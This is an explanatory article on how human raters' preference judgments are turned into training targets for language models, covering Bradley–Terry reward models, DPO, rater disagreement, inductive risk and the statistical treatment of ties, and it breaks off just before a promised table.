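# How Raters' Judgments Become Training Targets for Language Models

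## The path from a rater's judgment to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments. Raters (also called annotators or labelers) compare or score a model's responses. Developers convert those judgments into numbers, and a training procedure uses them to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses raters preferred. Developers rely on RLHF mostly for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a story is engaging. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) counts the collection of this data among the most opaque parts of the process.

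Suppose five raters compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Each gives a score from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better), with 0 meaning that neither is better. The scores are +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3. Even if nobody makes a mistake, ordinary processing can turn these scores into a clear win for A or a tie, and some pipelines would discard the pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the −3 reflects a slip, a different taste, or a serious fault in A that the other four raters overlooked.

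### What raters see and what they record

A rater usually sees a prompt or a whole conversation, two responses side by side, and written instructions. A raw judgment is what one rater records about one item, and its form depends on the answer options the rater is given.

The simplest format is a forced choice between A and B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a format close to this in an early demonstration of the method, with simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Raters watched two video clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them.

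A graded comparison records how strongly a rater prefers one response, as well as which one they prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an open dataset from Nvidia, used six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). It omitted 0 to discourage neutral ratings and added a seventh option for cases where neither response was valid. The five-rater example uses a seven-point scale that includes 0. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five points with "about the same" in the middle, while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, as Lambert reports, used eight. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so every rater has to favor one response.

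Raters can also score each response separately, say from 1 to 5. The difference between two such scores approximates a direct comparison but misses some preferences. In the HelpSteer2 data, where the same raters did both tasks, the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the direct comparison. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters comparing them directly still favored one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found, in early experiments, that preferences converted from separate ratings made comparatively poor training data for the kind of model described below. They suspect that people apply different expectations when rating responses one at a time than when choosing between them. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building such models for Chinese, combined the formats by having raters score every response and then directly compare those with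 equal scores.

Judgments in any format usually end up as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. When responses are rated separately, the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response. When a rater ranks several responses, every two responses in the ranking form a pair, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Those pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert describes the usual remedy of averaging the loss over all pairs from one prompt so that long rankings do not dominate. For graded comparisons, the most common practice is to record which response the rater preferred but not how strongly. A slight preference for A over B is then recorded the same way as a judgment that B is unusable.

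The "chosen" response is the one the rater preferred in a pair, but both responses may be wrong.

### From pairs to a score

A reward model is a model that developers train on these judgments so that it gives any response a single score, its reward. In the standard design it is itself a language model with a small extra layer on top. It reads the prompt and one response, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. During training it scores both responses of a pair separately, and only the difference between the two scores enters the calculation. That difference is the reward gap, written here as d:

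d = reward of A − reward of B

To connect the gap with what raters do, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is the logistic function of the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. As in chess, only the difference matters, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself, and adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the chance unchanged.

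Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which A is the chosen response, the quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

loss = −ln σ(d)

If the model scores A 2 points above B, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores B 2 points above A, the loss is 2.13. This calculation is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

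Most users of the Bradley–Terry formula know it is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defends the formula because it gives a simple loss, and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic. When there is more than one rater, the formula also combines their comparisons into one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the choice of pairs, the handling of labels and the loss together determine whose views that score reflects, and how much, so pooling does not recover a neutral human preference. This seems right, so the steps before training deserve as much scrutiny as the training itself.

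### From the score to the language model

The language model whose behavior developers want to change is called the policy. In the classic procedure, the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. Without a constraint, this would push the policy toward odd text that happens to score well but is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. So developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty.

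This problem has an exact solution on paper. The ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two responses to the same prompt the rescaling cancels:

odds of A against B under the policy = odds under the reference model × e^(d/β)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this relation to remove the reward model from the procedure. If a reward determines an ideal policy, then a policy also determines a reward, up to a constant that drops out of every comparison. They therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward gap used to stand:

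d = β ln(policy's probability of A / reference's probability of A) − β ln(policy's probability of B / reference's probability of B)

and minimized the same logistic loss on the same preference pairs. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the push is stronger for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. What DPO does not change is the dependence on the labels. A decision about ties or disagreeing raters reaches the policy by either route.

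Raters' judgments can also shape models built by teams that never worked with those raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this stage of training, collected no new human labels. It trained its policy against an existing public reward model, using only the prompts from an older preference dataset. Teams that work this way inherit the decisions that the reward model's makers made about their raters. Lambert notes that many newcomers use ready-made reward models or AI-generated feedback because human data is expensive.

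### How a target sets the reward gap

A training target is the label or number that the loss pushes the model to reproduce. In a comparison of A and B, the target is 1 if A won outright and 0 if B did. These are hard labels. The mathematics also allows soft labels, which are targets between 0 and 1, such as 0.7. Christiano and colleagues recorded each judgment by dividing one unit between two clips, with half going to each when the rater called them equally good.

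Now let a share p of the targets for a pair favor A. It makes no difference whether this is one soft label of 0.75 or four hard labels of which three favor A, because the average loss is the same:

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

To find the gap with the lowest loss, take the slope with respect to d. The slope of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of ln(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). Hence

L′(d) = −p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p

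The slope is zero exactly where σ(d) = p, that is, where the predicted chance of preferring A equals the share of targets favoring A. For any p strictly between 0 and 1 this is the only minimum, since the curve bends upward everywhere. Solving 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = p for d gives

**d = ln(p / (1 − p))**

| Share of targets favoring A | Reward gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
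| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | no finite value |

The gap grows faster as the share approaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the gap, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40. At a share of 1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at 5, and 0.000045 at 10. This loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum, so a hard label always pushes the model to widen the gap.

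Both the sign and the size of the gap affect the policy. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(10d), which is about 58 for a share of 0.6 and about 59,000 for a share of 0.75. These factors are less extreme than they look because the odds compare two particular texts, each very improbable to begin with, but a modest change in the target can still produce a large change in the odds.

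*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B in the data (p = 1), the ideal policy gives B a probability of zero, however large β is, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model has no effect. Small samples make this worse, because A can win every comparison even when some people prefer B. If 80% of people would prefer A, the reward gap that fits them is ln 4, or about 1.39. But a single rater always produces a share of 0 or 1, and five raters drawn at random will all choose A about a third of the time.

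In practice reward gaps stay finite. The formula assumes each pair's gap can move freely, but a real reward model uses the same weights for every pair, usually makes only one pass over the data, and is often trained on similar pairs with opposite labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models end up underfitting hard labels, which they consider a useful accident because it keeps the policy near its reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The formula is best read as the gap each pair pushes the model toward. How close the model gets depends on the rest of the data and on when training stops.

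### The decisions that produce the target

Almost everything a developer does to raw judgments before training changes p, or the loss around it, or removes the pair. A practitioner tends to meet the decisions in this order:

1. Ties: a judgment that neither response is better can become a target of one half, drop out of the data, or get a category of its own in the model.
2. Combining raters, or aggregation: several raters' judgments of one pair become a single target or a set of targets.
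3. Strength: "much better" may count for more than "slightly better", for instance through a margin, which is a minimum reward gap built into the loss.
4. Label smoothing: hard labels move toward one half by a fixed amount, to allow for possible errors.
5. Filtering: the developer removes some items or some raters altogether.

Real pipelines reorder, merge and skip these steps. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor to the Nvidia dataset above, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered first. They gathered at least three judgments per pair and dropped every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. They then averaged the three, rounded to a whole number, and excluded pairs that came out at 0 from reward-model training. Raters in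 that project could not enter a 0, so every 0 came from averaging raters who had picked opposite sides, whereas a tie in the data of Christiano and colleagues was a rater's own answer.

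## Deciding what disagreement between raters means

In the five-rater example, three people slightly preferred A, one had no preference, and the fifth gave −3. Before combining the scores, a developer has to decide why the fifth rater gave that score. The fifth rater may have misclicked, or the other four may have missed a false statement in A. The fifth rater may also have understood an ambiguous prompt differently, may just dislike long answers, or may find something in A morally wrong that the others do not.

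If raters disagree because one of them made a slip, it makes sense to correct it, and if the prompt was ambiguous, it makes sense to rewrite it. If they differ in tastes or values, nothing has gone wrong, and the developer has to decide how much the dissenting rater's view should count. Every later step, from handling ties to filtering, relies on some answer to this question.

### How often raters disagree, and about what

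In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets to learn why raters disagree. Most public datasets had only one label per pair, so the team first released the individual judgments behind the labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The team treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

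The researchers called a pair disputed if raters favored different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

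| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
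| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in the first category was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. The model could fairly take this as a request to describe what such a server does, as it did in one response, or to start behaving like one, as it did in the other.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that a careful reader can usually find a reason to prefer either response. It doesn't show how often raters make careless mistakes. Researchers assigned the causes, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a κ of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two responses nearly always differ in length, so researchers can cite length as the cause even when the dissenting rater had another reason or wasn't paying attention.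 The last category covers errors in the responses that some raters missed or thought minor, and no category covers a rater who clicked the wrong button.

The team also trained reward models on these data and tested them on held-out pairs. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred when raters had agreed, 80% when they had disagreed, and 82% when they had strongly preferred opposite responses. These chances correspond to reward gaps of about 1.3 to 1.5. Training on every rater's label separately lowered the three figures to 67%, 66% and 69%, but left them just as close together. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels was slightly less confident on disputed pairs, as it should be, at 72% compared with 75% on agreed pairs.

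The best gap is zero for an evenly split pair that the model trains on. For a new pair, though, the model has to infer from the text alone that people would disagree. A single score per response can't record that disagreement separately, because a gap of zero has to mean both "equally good" and "people are split".

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. They measured how often each model ranked a random pair that raters disputed as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. The researchers suggest using such a model as a cheaper substitute for several raters per pair, although at these scores it would miss many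 disputes.

Automated evaluation has the same weakness. A language model used as the judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on.

### What the rater is there to do

When raters disagree, whether it is bad for a reward model to favor one side depends on the role the raters were meant to play. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three conceptions of that role and argues that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

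On the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle themselves. A designer who disagrees with a rater can overrule them. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff for hiring raters.

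On the evidence model, raters know something that the designers don't. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a fact about a community, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with the raters therefore have a reason to change their minds. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work under this model because the team let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not screen them for agreement.

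In the authority model, raters have a say because of whom they represent, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. The raters have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to accept their decisions as binding, so hiring crowdworkers is not enough. Coyne notes that few datasets are representative and that developers seldom explicitly agree to be bound. A developer who claims to have trained a model on what the public decided therefore needs to show that it met both conditions, not just that it used many raters.

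Each conception leads to different working practices:

| Role of the rater | Whom to select | How to check the judgments | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between raters | One label, treating dissent as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | One label is usually defensible |
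| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | By a rule that is fair to those represented |

Agreement is a useful check on facts, because raters who are right more often than not and who err independently tend to converge on the truth, but it is the wrong check on a community's views. If 40% of a population dislikes a response, a representative sample of raters should disagree about it, and a developer who rewards raters for agreeing will make the data less accurate.

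Under the extension model, a designer can look at the pair that five raters scored and discard the −3. If the question is factual and the fifth rater is the only expert, the −3 may deserve more weight than the other four scores combined. A developer estimating public taste should count it as one response in five. A developer who has granted the raters authority cannot discard it just because it is unusual.

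Problems arise when a project mixes these roles. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because removing raters who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that gave the raters their standing. A developer who does this and then presents the result as the public's choice appears to share responsibility for it while keeping control. Instructions can also leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's developers asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying whose standard of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain the low agreement in such datasets. This is untested but plausible, since two people with identical values can disagree if one answers for the company and the other for themselves.

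### Whether there is a preference to report

All three conceptions assume that raters have a view to report. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, found that work on human feedback often assumes that preferences are stable, universal and objective. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some recorded judgments express no preference at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine judgments.

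Ghafouri and colleagues begin their argument with survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at two different times. Later work in psychology showed that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which matter most for deciding how a model should behave.

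They tested this on two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked with language models about topics of their own choosing and rated the responses, with no guidelines on what a good response is. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

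In the other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

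These examples don't show how common the problem is. The researchers chose the 44 PRISM cases because they were inconsistent, and say that they can't estimate base rates from them. They had started with 136 pairs that had conflicting scores, but the two responses were identical in only 65 of those, and it isn't inconsistent to rate two different replies to "Hello" differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This is the paper's most quoted result, but it needs even more caution. They measure inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme with how much that rater's scores vary in general, without using repeated judgments. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about self-harm could therefore count as inconsistent.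 The detailed results also show that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) change when only the more consistent raters count. Another 11 change when only the less consistent raters count, and the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

The strongest reply to the whole critique is that unstable preferences are still preferences, and that the standard method was built for them. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose inconsistently. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, the matching reward gap is 1.10, which sensibly describes a weak preference. Random answers pull the share toward one half and shrink the gap, but on average they don't reverse it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on a constructed preference can be defensible, but they object that some of the variation depends on features a model should not learn, such as surface wording.

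Their own data support this reply in one case but not in another. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes canceled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor prompts, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not remove a shift that many of them share. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have taken the second reactor prompt, which mentioned maximizing power output, for an engineering question. Even so, the comparison suggests that instability in individual raters is mostly a reason to collect more judgments, while a shift in the average between equivalent wordings is a reason to fix the question.

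### Which part is a value judgment

Better data can settle only some of these questions. As a working test, a choice is a value judgment to the extent that a developer could not settle it even with perfect knowledge of what every rater thinks, why they think it, and what they would say on reflection.

Suppose response A gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and the −3 came from a pharmacist. With perfect knowledge, we would see that the other four raters had missed the mistake and would change their scores once they saw it. We would check the dose itself in a reference book, since all five raters could be wrong about it. After that, little would remain to decide, except perhaps how heavily to weigh an error against a clearer explanation.

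When raters disagree about style, a developer might learn that 60% of users want shorter answers, and how much each user cares. The developer would still have to decide whether the model should follow the majority, vary its length or keep to a house style. Coyne would generally leave such decisions to the designers, because it is their product and no one else has much standing to object. Leaving them to the designers is also a value judgment, though a fairly harmless one.

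MultiPref includes a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods. Perfect knowledge of the raters would show how many people object and how firmly, but not whose views should count or whether a majority may decide for everyone. Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies, including whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether the model should say so is a separate question, and one can reasonably think that accuracy should prevail whatever a representative panel prefers.

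### Why error costs matter even for facts

Developers seldom know that a dissenting judgment is a slip. At best they have a probability that it is, and they must decide how high that probability has to be before they act on it. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. The argument is that, because any inference can be wrong, the practical consequences of error should influence how much evidence we demand. The overview article *Inductive Risk* traces this view to Richard Rudner in 1953. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended it to earlier stages of research, including how scientists characterize their data, using studies of the toxic pollutant dioxin as examples.

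The argument carries over to raters with a little arithmetic. Let q be the probability that a judgment is mistaken, S the cost of discarding a sound judgment, and M the cost of keeping a mistaken one. Discarding has an expected cost of (1 − q)S and keeping has an expected cost of qM. So discarding is better only if

q > S / (S + M)

If losing a sound judgment and keeping a mistaken one are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If losing a sound judgment is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. A developer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the −3 was a slip could drop it when the responses are poems and keep it when they are medical advice. Learning more about the rater changes q but not S or M. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the right cutoff for their own checks depends on how bad losing valid data is relative to keeping invalid data.

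*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends two objections to that argument. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Keeping a soft label instead of declaring a winner follows the same advice and avoids an early threshold. But the soft label still sets a reward gap, and the trained model still has to write one response or another. Isaac Levi objected that deciding what to believe, unlike deciding how to act, does not presuppose value judgments. His objection has little force here, because choosing a training target is a decision about how to act.

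### Finding out what a dissent is

The easiest check is to show raters some of the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of how language models use stored information about their users, did this with ten raters after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. The raters preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when their first preference had been slight. If a rater picks the favored response with the same probability each time, 68% agreement implies a probability of 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two raters with the same tastes would then disagree on 32% of pairs. So some of the disagreement between raters may just be each rater's own inconsistency. The sample is small, and the true rate of repeat agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

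Raters are more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity. To catch inattention, the study also included pairs of identical responses, which raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. A developer should measure consistency on the actual task instead of using a figure from another one.

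Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this still gives only a rough score for an individual. If a rater's repeat answers match their earlier ones 70% of the time over 20 repeats, the standard error is 10 points. For important datasets, they also recommend rewording 10–15% of the items, and for research, they add interviews with 10 to 20 raters.

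Written reasons can reveal a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the designers meant "informative", which repeats can't detect. They are also the quickest way to separate a factual objection from a matter of taste. If a rater writes that A gives the wrong dose, for example, a developer can look up the dose. Reasons are most useful for strong dissents like the −3, and asking for them only there limits the extra work. Raters may invent a reason afterward, so a developer should treat a note as a lead to check.

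It also helps to check whether dissent correlates with raters' backgrounds. If raters who share a background tend to dissent on the same topic, they are probably not making random slips, and more likely differ from other raters in their values or in how they read the question. A weak correlation is much weaker evidence about the cause. In PluriHarms, rater traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lay between prompts by design, which limits how much traits could explain. They also found that some traits mattered more for particular harms, such as harm to children, so it is better to check each topic separately than the whole dataset at once. With dozens of traits and topics, some correlations will appear by chance, so a developer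 should confirm them on new data.

Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relationship between their measure of rater inconsistency and raters' demographic and psychological traits, so these traits did not help identify unstable raters.

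## What to do with ties

One of the five raters scored the pair 0. Before deciding what to do with that score, a developer needs some idea of what the rater meant by it. A tie can mean at least five things:

- Both responses are equally good.
- Both are equally bad.
- They are good in ways that are too different to weigh against each other, such as one warm answer and one precise answer.
- The rater can't tell which is better, perhaps because the question is about tax law and the rater knows none.
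- The rater made no effort and clicked the middle of the scale.

Only the first two mean that the responses have equal value. A small improvement to one response can help tell equality from incomparability. If A and B are exactly equal, correcting a typo in A should make A better. If a careful rater still can't choose after the correction, the two were probably hard to compare rather than equal. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes ties from pairs that a person's preferences leave unranked.

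### What the rating interface can record

| Options the rater has | What the data can separate | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Nothing | All five kinds of tie become a win for one side |
| A, B or tie | Nothing | All five kinds share one button |
| A, B, equal, or can't compare | Equal from incomparable | Equally good and equally bad |
| A, B, both or neither | Equally good from equally bad | Incomparable, can't tell, no effort |
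| Accept or reject each response | Both acceptable from both unacceptable | Which of two accepted responses is better |
| A score for each response | Both good from both bad | Real equality and a coarse scale |

When raters called a pair incomparable, Christiano and colleagues left it out of the data. No format gives raters an option to report that they made little effort, so only checks such as repeated items can reveal it.

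Equal scores are weak evidence that two responses are equally good when the scale has few steps. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests automated judges of research ideas, reports that language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave ties in more than 40–60% of comparisons. Reward models that output decimals tied far less. People rating from 1 to 5 face the same limit, so developers should trust two 4s less than an explicit answer of "equal" as evidence of a tie.

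### What draws mean on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as in chess. It counts a draw as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether a draw shows that two models are equally able.

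They took three public sets of votes from the site (106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes), in which 30–40% of results were draws. They went through the votes in order and used four rating systems to predict each result, including draws, from the ratings so far. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by 0.5–3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

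Tang and colleagues then had a language model rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings was only very weakly related to the chance of a draw.

This finding is a good reason to be careful with draws when ranking models, but it applies only partly to reward models. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question perfectly, so a draw is little evidence of how the models compare. It is still a correct judgment of the two answers, and equal rewards may be exactly right for that pair. The finding also suggests that ties are not a random sample of the data, so a developer who drops them will probably remove more easy and factual prompts than open-ended ones.

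### Forbidding, dropping and splitting

A developer who forbids ties gets some information that a tie button would hide, since a rater with a slight leaning has to reveal it. A rater with no leaning has to guess. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that such guesses are random. The chance that the data record A as the winner is then

P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)

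If undecided raters guess at random, forbidding ties gives the same target on average as assigning winners at random or counting half a win for each side, but half-wins add no noise. In the five-rater example, counting the 0 as half a win gives A 3.5 wins out of 5, a target of 0.70 and a reward gap of 0.85. A coin flip would give a target of either 0.80 or 0.60. Real guesses may be worse than random if raters who can't decide tend to pick the first response or the longer one.

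Dataset builders sometimes pick a winner between tied answers without disclosing it. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset scored by GPT-4. Two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but the dataset lists one as chosen and the other as rejected.

Dropping the tie in the five-rater example leaves three wins for A and one for B, so the target is 0.75 and the gap is 1.10.

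Large projects have commonly discarded ties. For Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, raters marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers merged the top two grades for training and discarded comparisons with the other two. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Meta as saying that it discarded "samples with similar responses" in its DPO training. Raters had stated a slight preference in the discarded comparisons, so Meta was removing near-ties as well as any exact ones.

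Evaluations can drop ties too. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark but left out its 102 tie cases because they did not fit the study's setup.

### Giving ties their own probability

The remaining option is to extend the Bradley–Terry model so that a tie is a third outcome. Two extensions from statistics are in use.

Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and will declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, α. With d as the reward gap and σ as the logistic function,

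P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

At α = 0 there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. (Other reward models learn several such thresholds, one for each grade of preference.)

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / Z

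P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z

P(tie) = 2ν / Z

where Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to one. The number ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1, evenly matched responses tie half the time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fitted this model to experts' comparisons of paintings and interpreted ν as the experts' tendency to find two paintings indistinguishable. Some works, including *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), write the formula without the 2, so their ν is twice as large for the same data.

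Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, with 40 wins for A, 20 for B and 40 ties. If the developer drops the ties, A has 40 of 60 wins and the gap between their scores is ln(40/20) = 0.69. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a win for each response, A has 60 of 100 wins and the gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41.

For Rao–Kupper, the two win probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so

d − α = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

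−d − α = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2d = 0.98, so the gap is 0.49. The threshold α is 0.90.

In Davidson's model, dividing the first formula by the second gives P(A wins) / P(B wins) = e^d. The observed ratio is 2, so the gap d is ln 2 = 0.69, and ν is 0.71.

Davidson's model therefore gives the same gap as dropping the ties. Z and ν cancel in the division, so the ties help determine ν but don't affect d. Davidson designed the model this way, on the principle that the ratio of A's wins to B's should depend only on the strengths of A and B. The model can also be read as two steps. The rater first either names a winner or doesn't, and if there is a winner, it is A with the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability σ(d). *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses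 a similar structure to model a language-model judge, which first either mentions a difference between two texts or doesn't, and if it does, says which text has more of the feature.

Under Rao–Kupper, ties do affect the estimated gap. Raters with a high threshold name a winner only when they perceive a large difference, and large perceived differences favor the better response more often than small ones do. A two-to-one lead among declared winners is then partly a product of the threshold, so the estimated gap is smaller than it would be for the same lead without ties.

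The choice matters more when nearly everyone ties. The last column of this table keeps the two-to-one ratio but has only three raters who name a winner:

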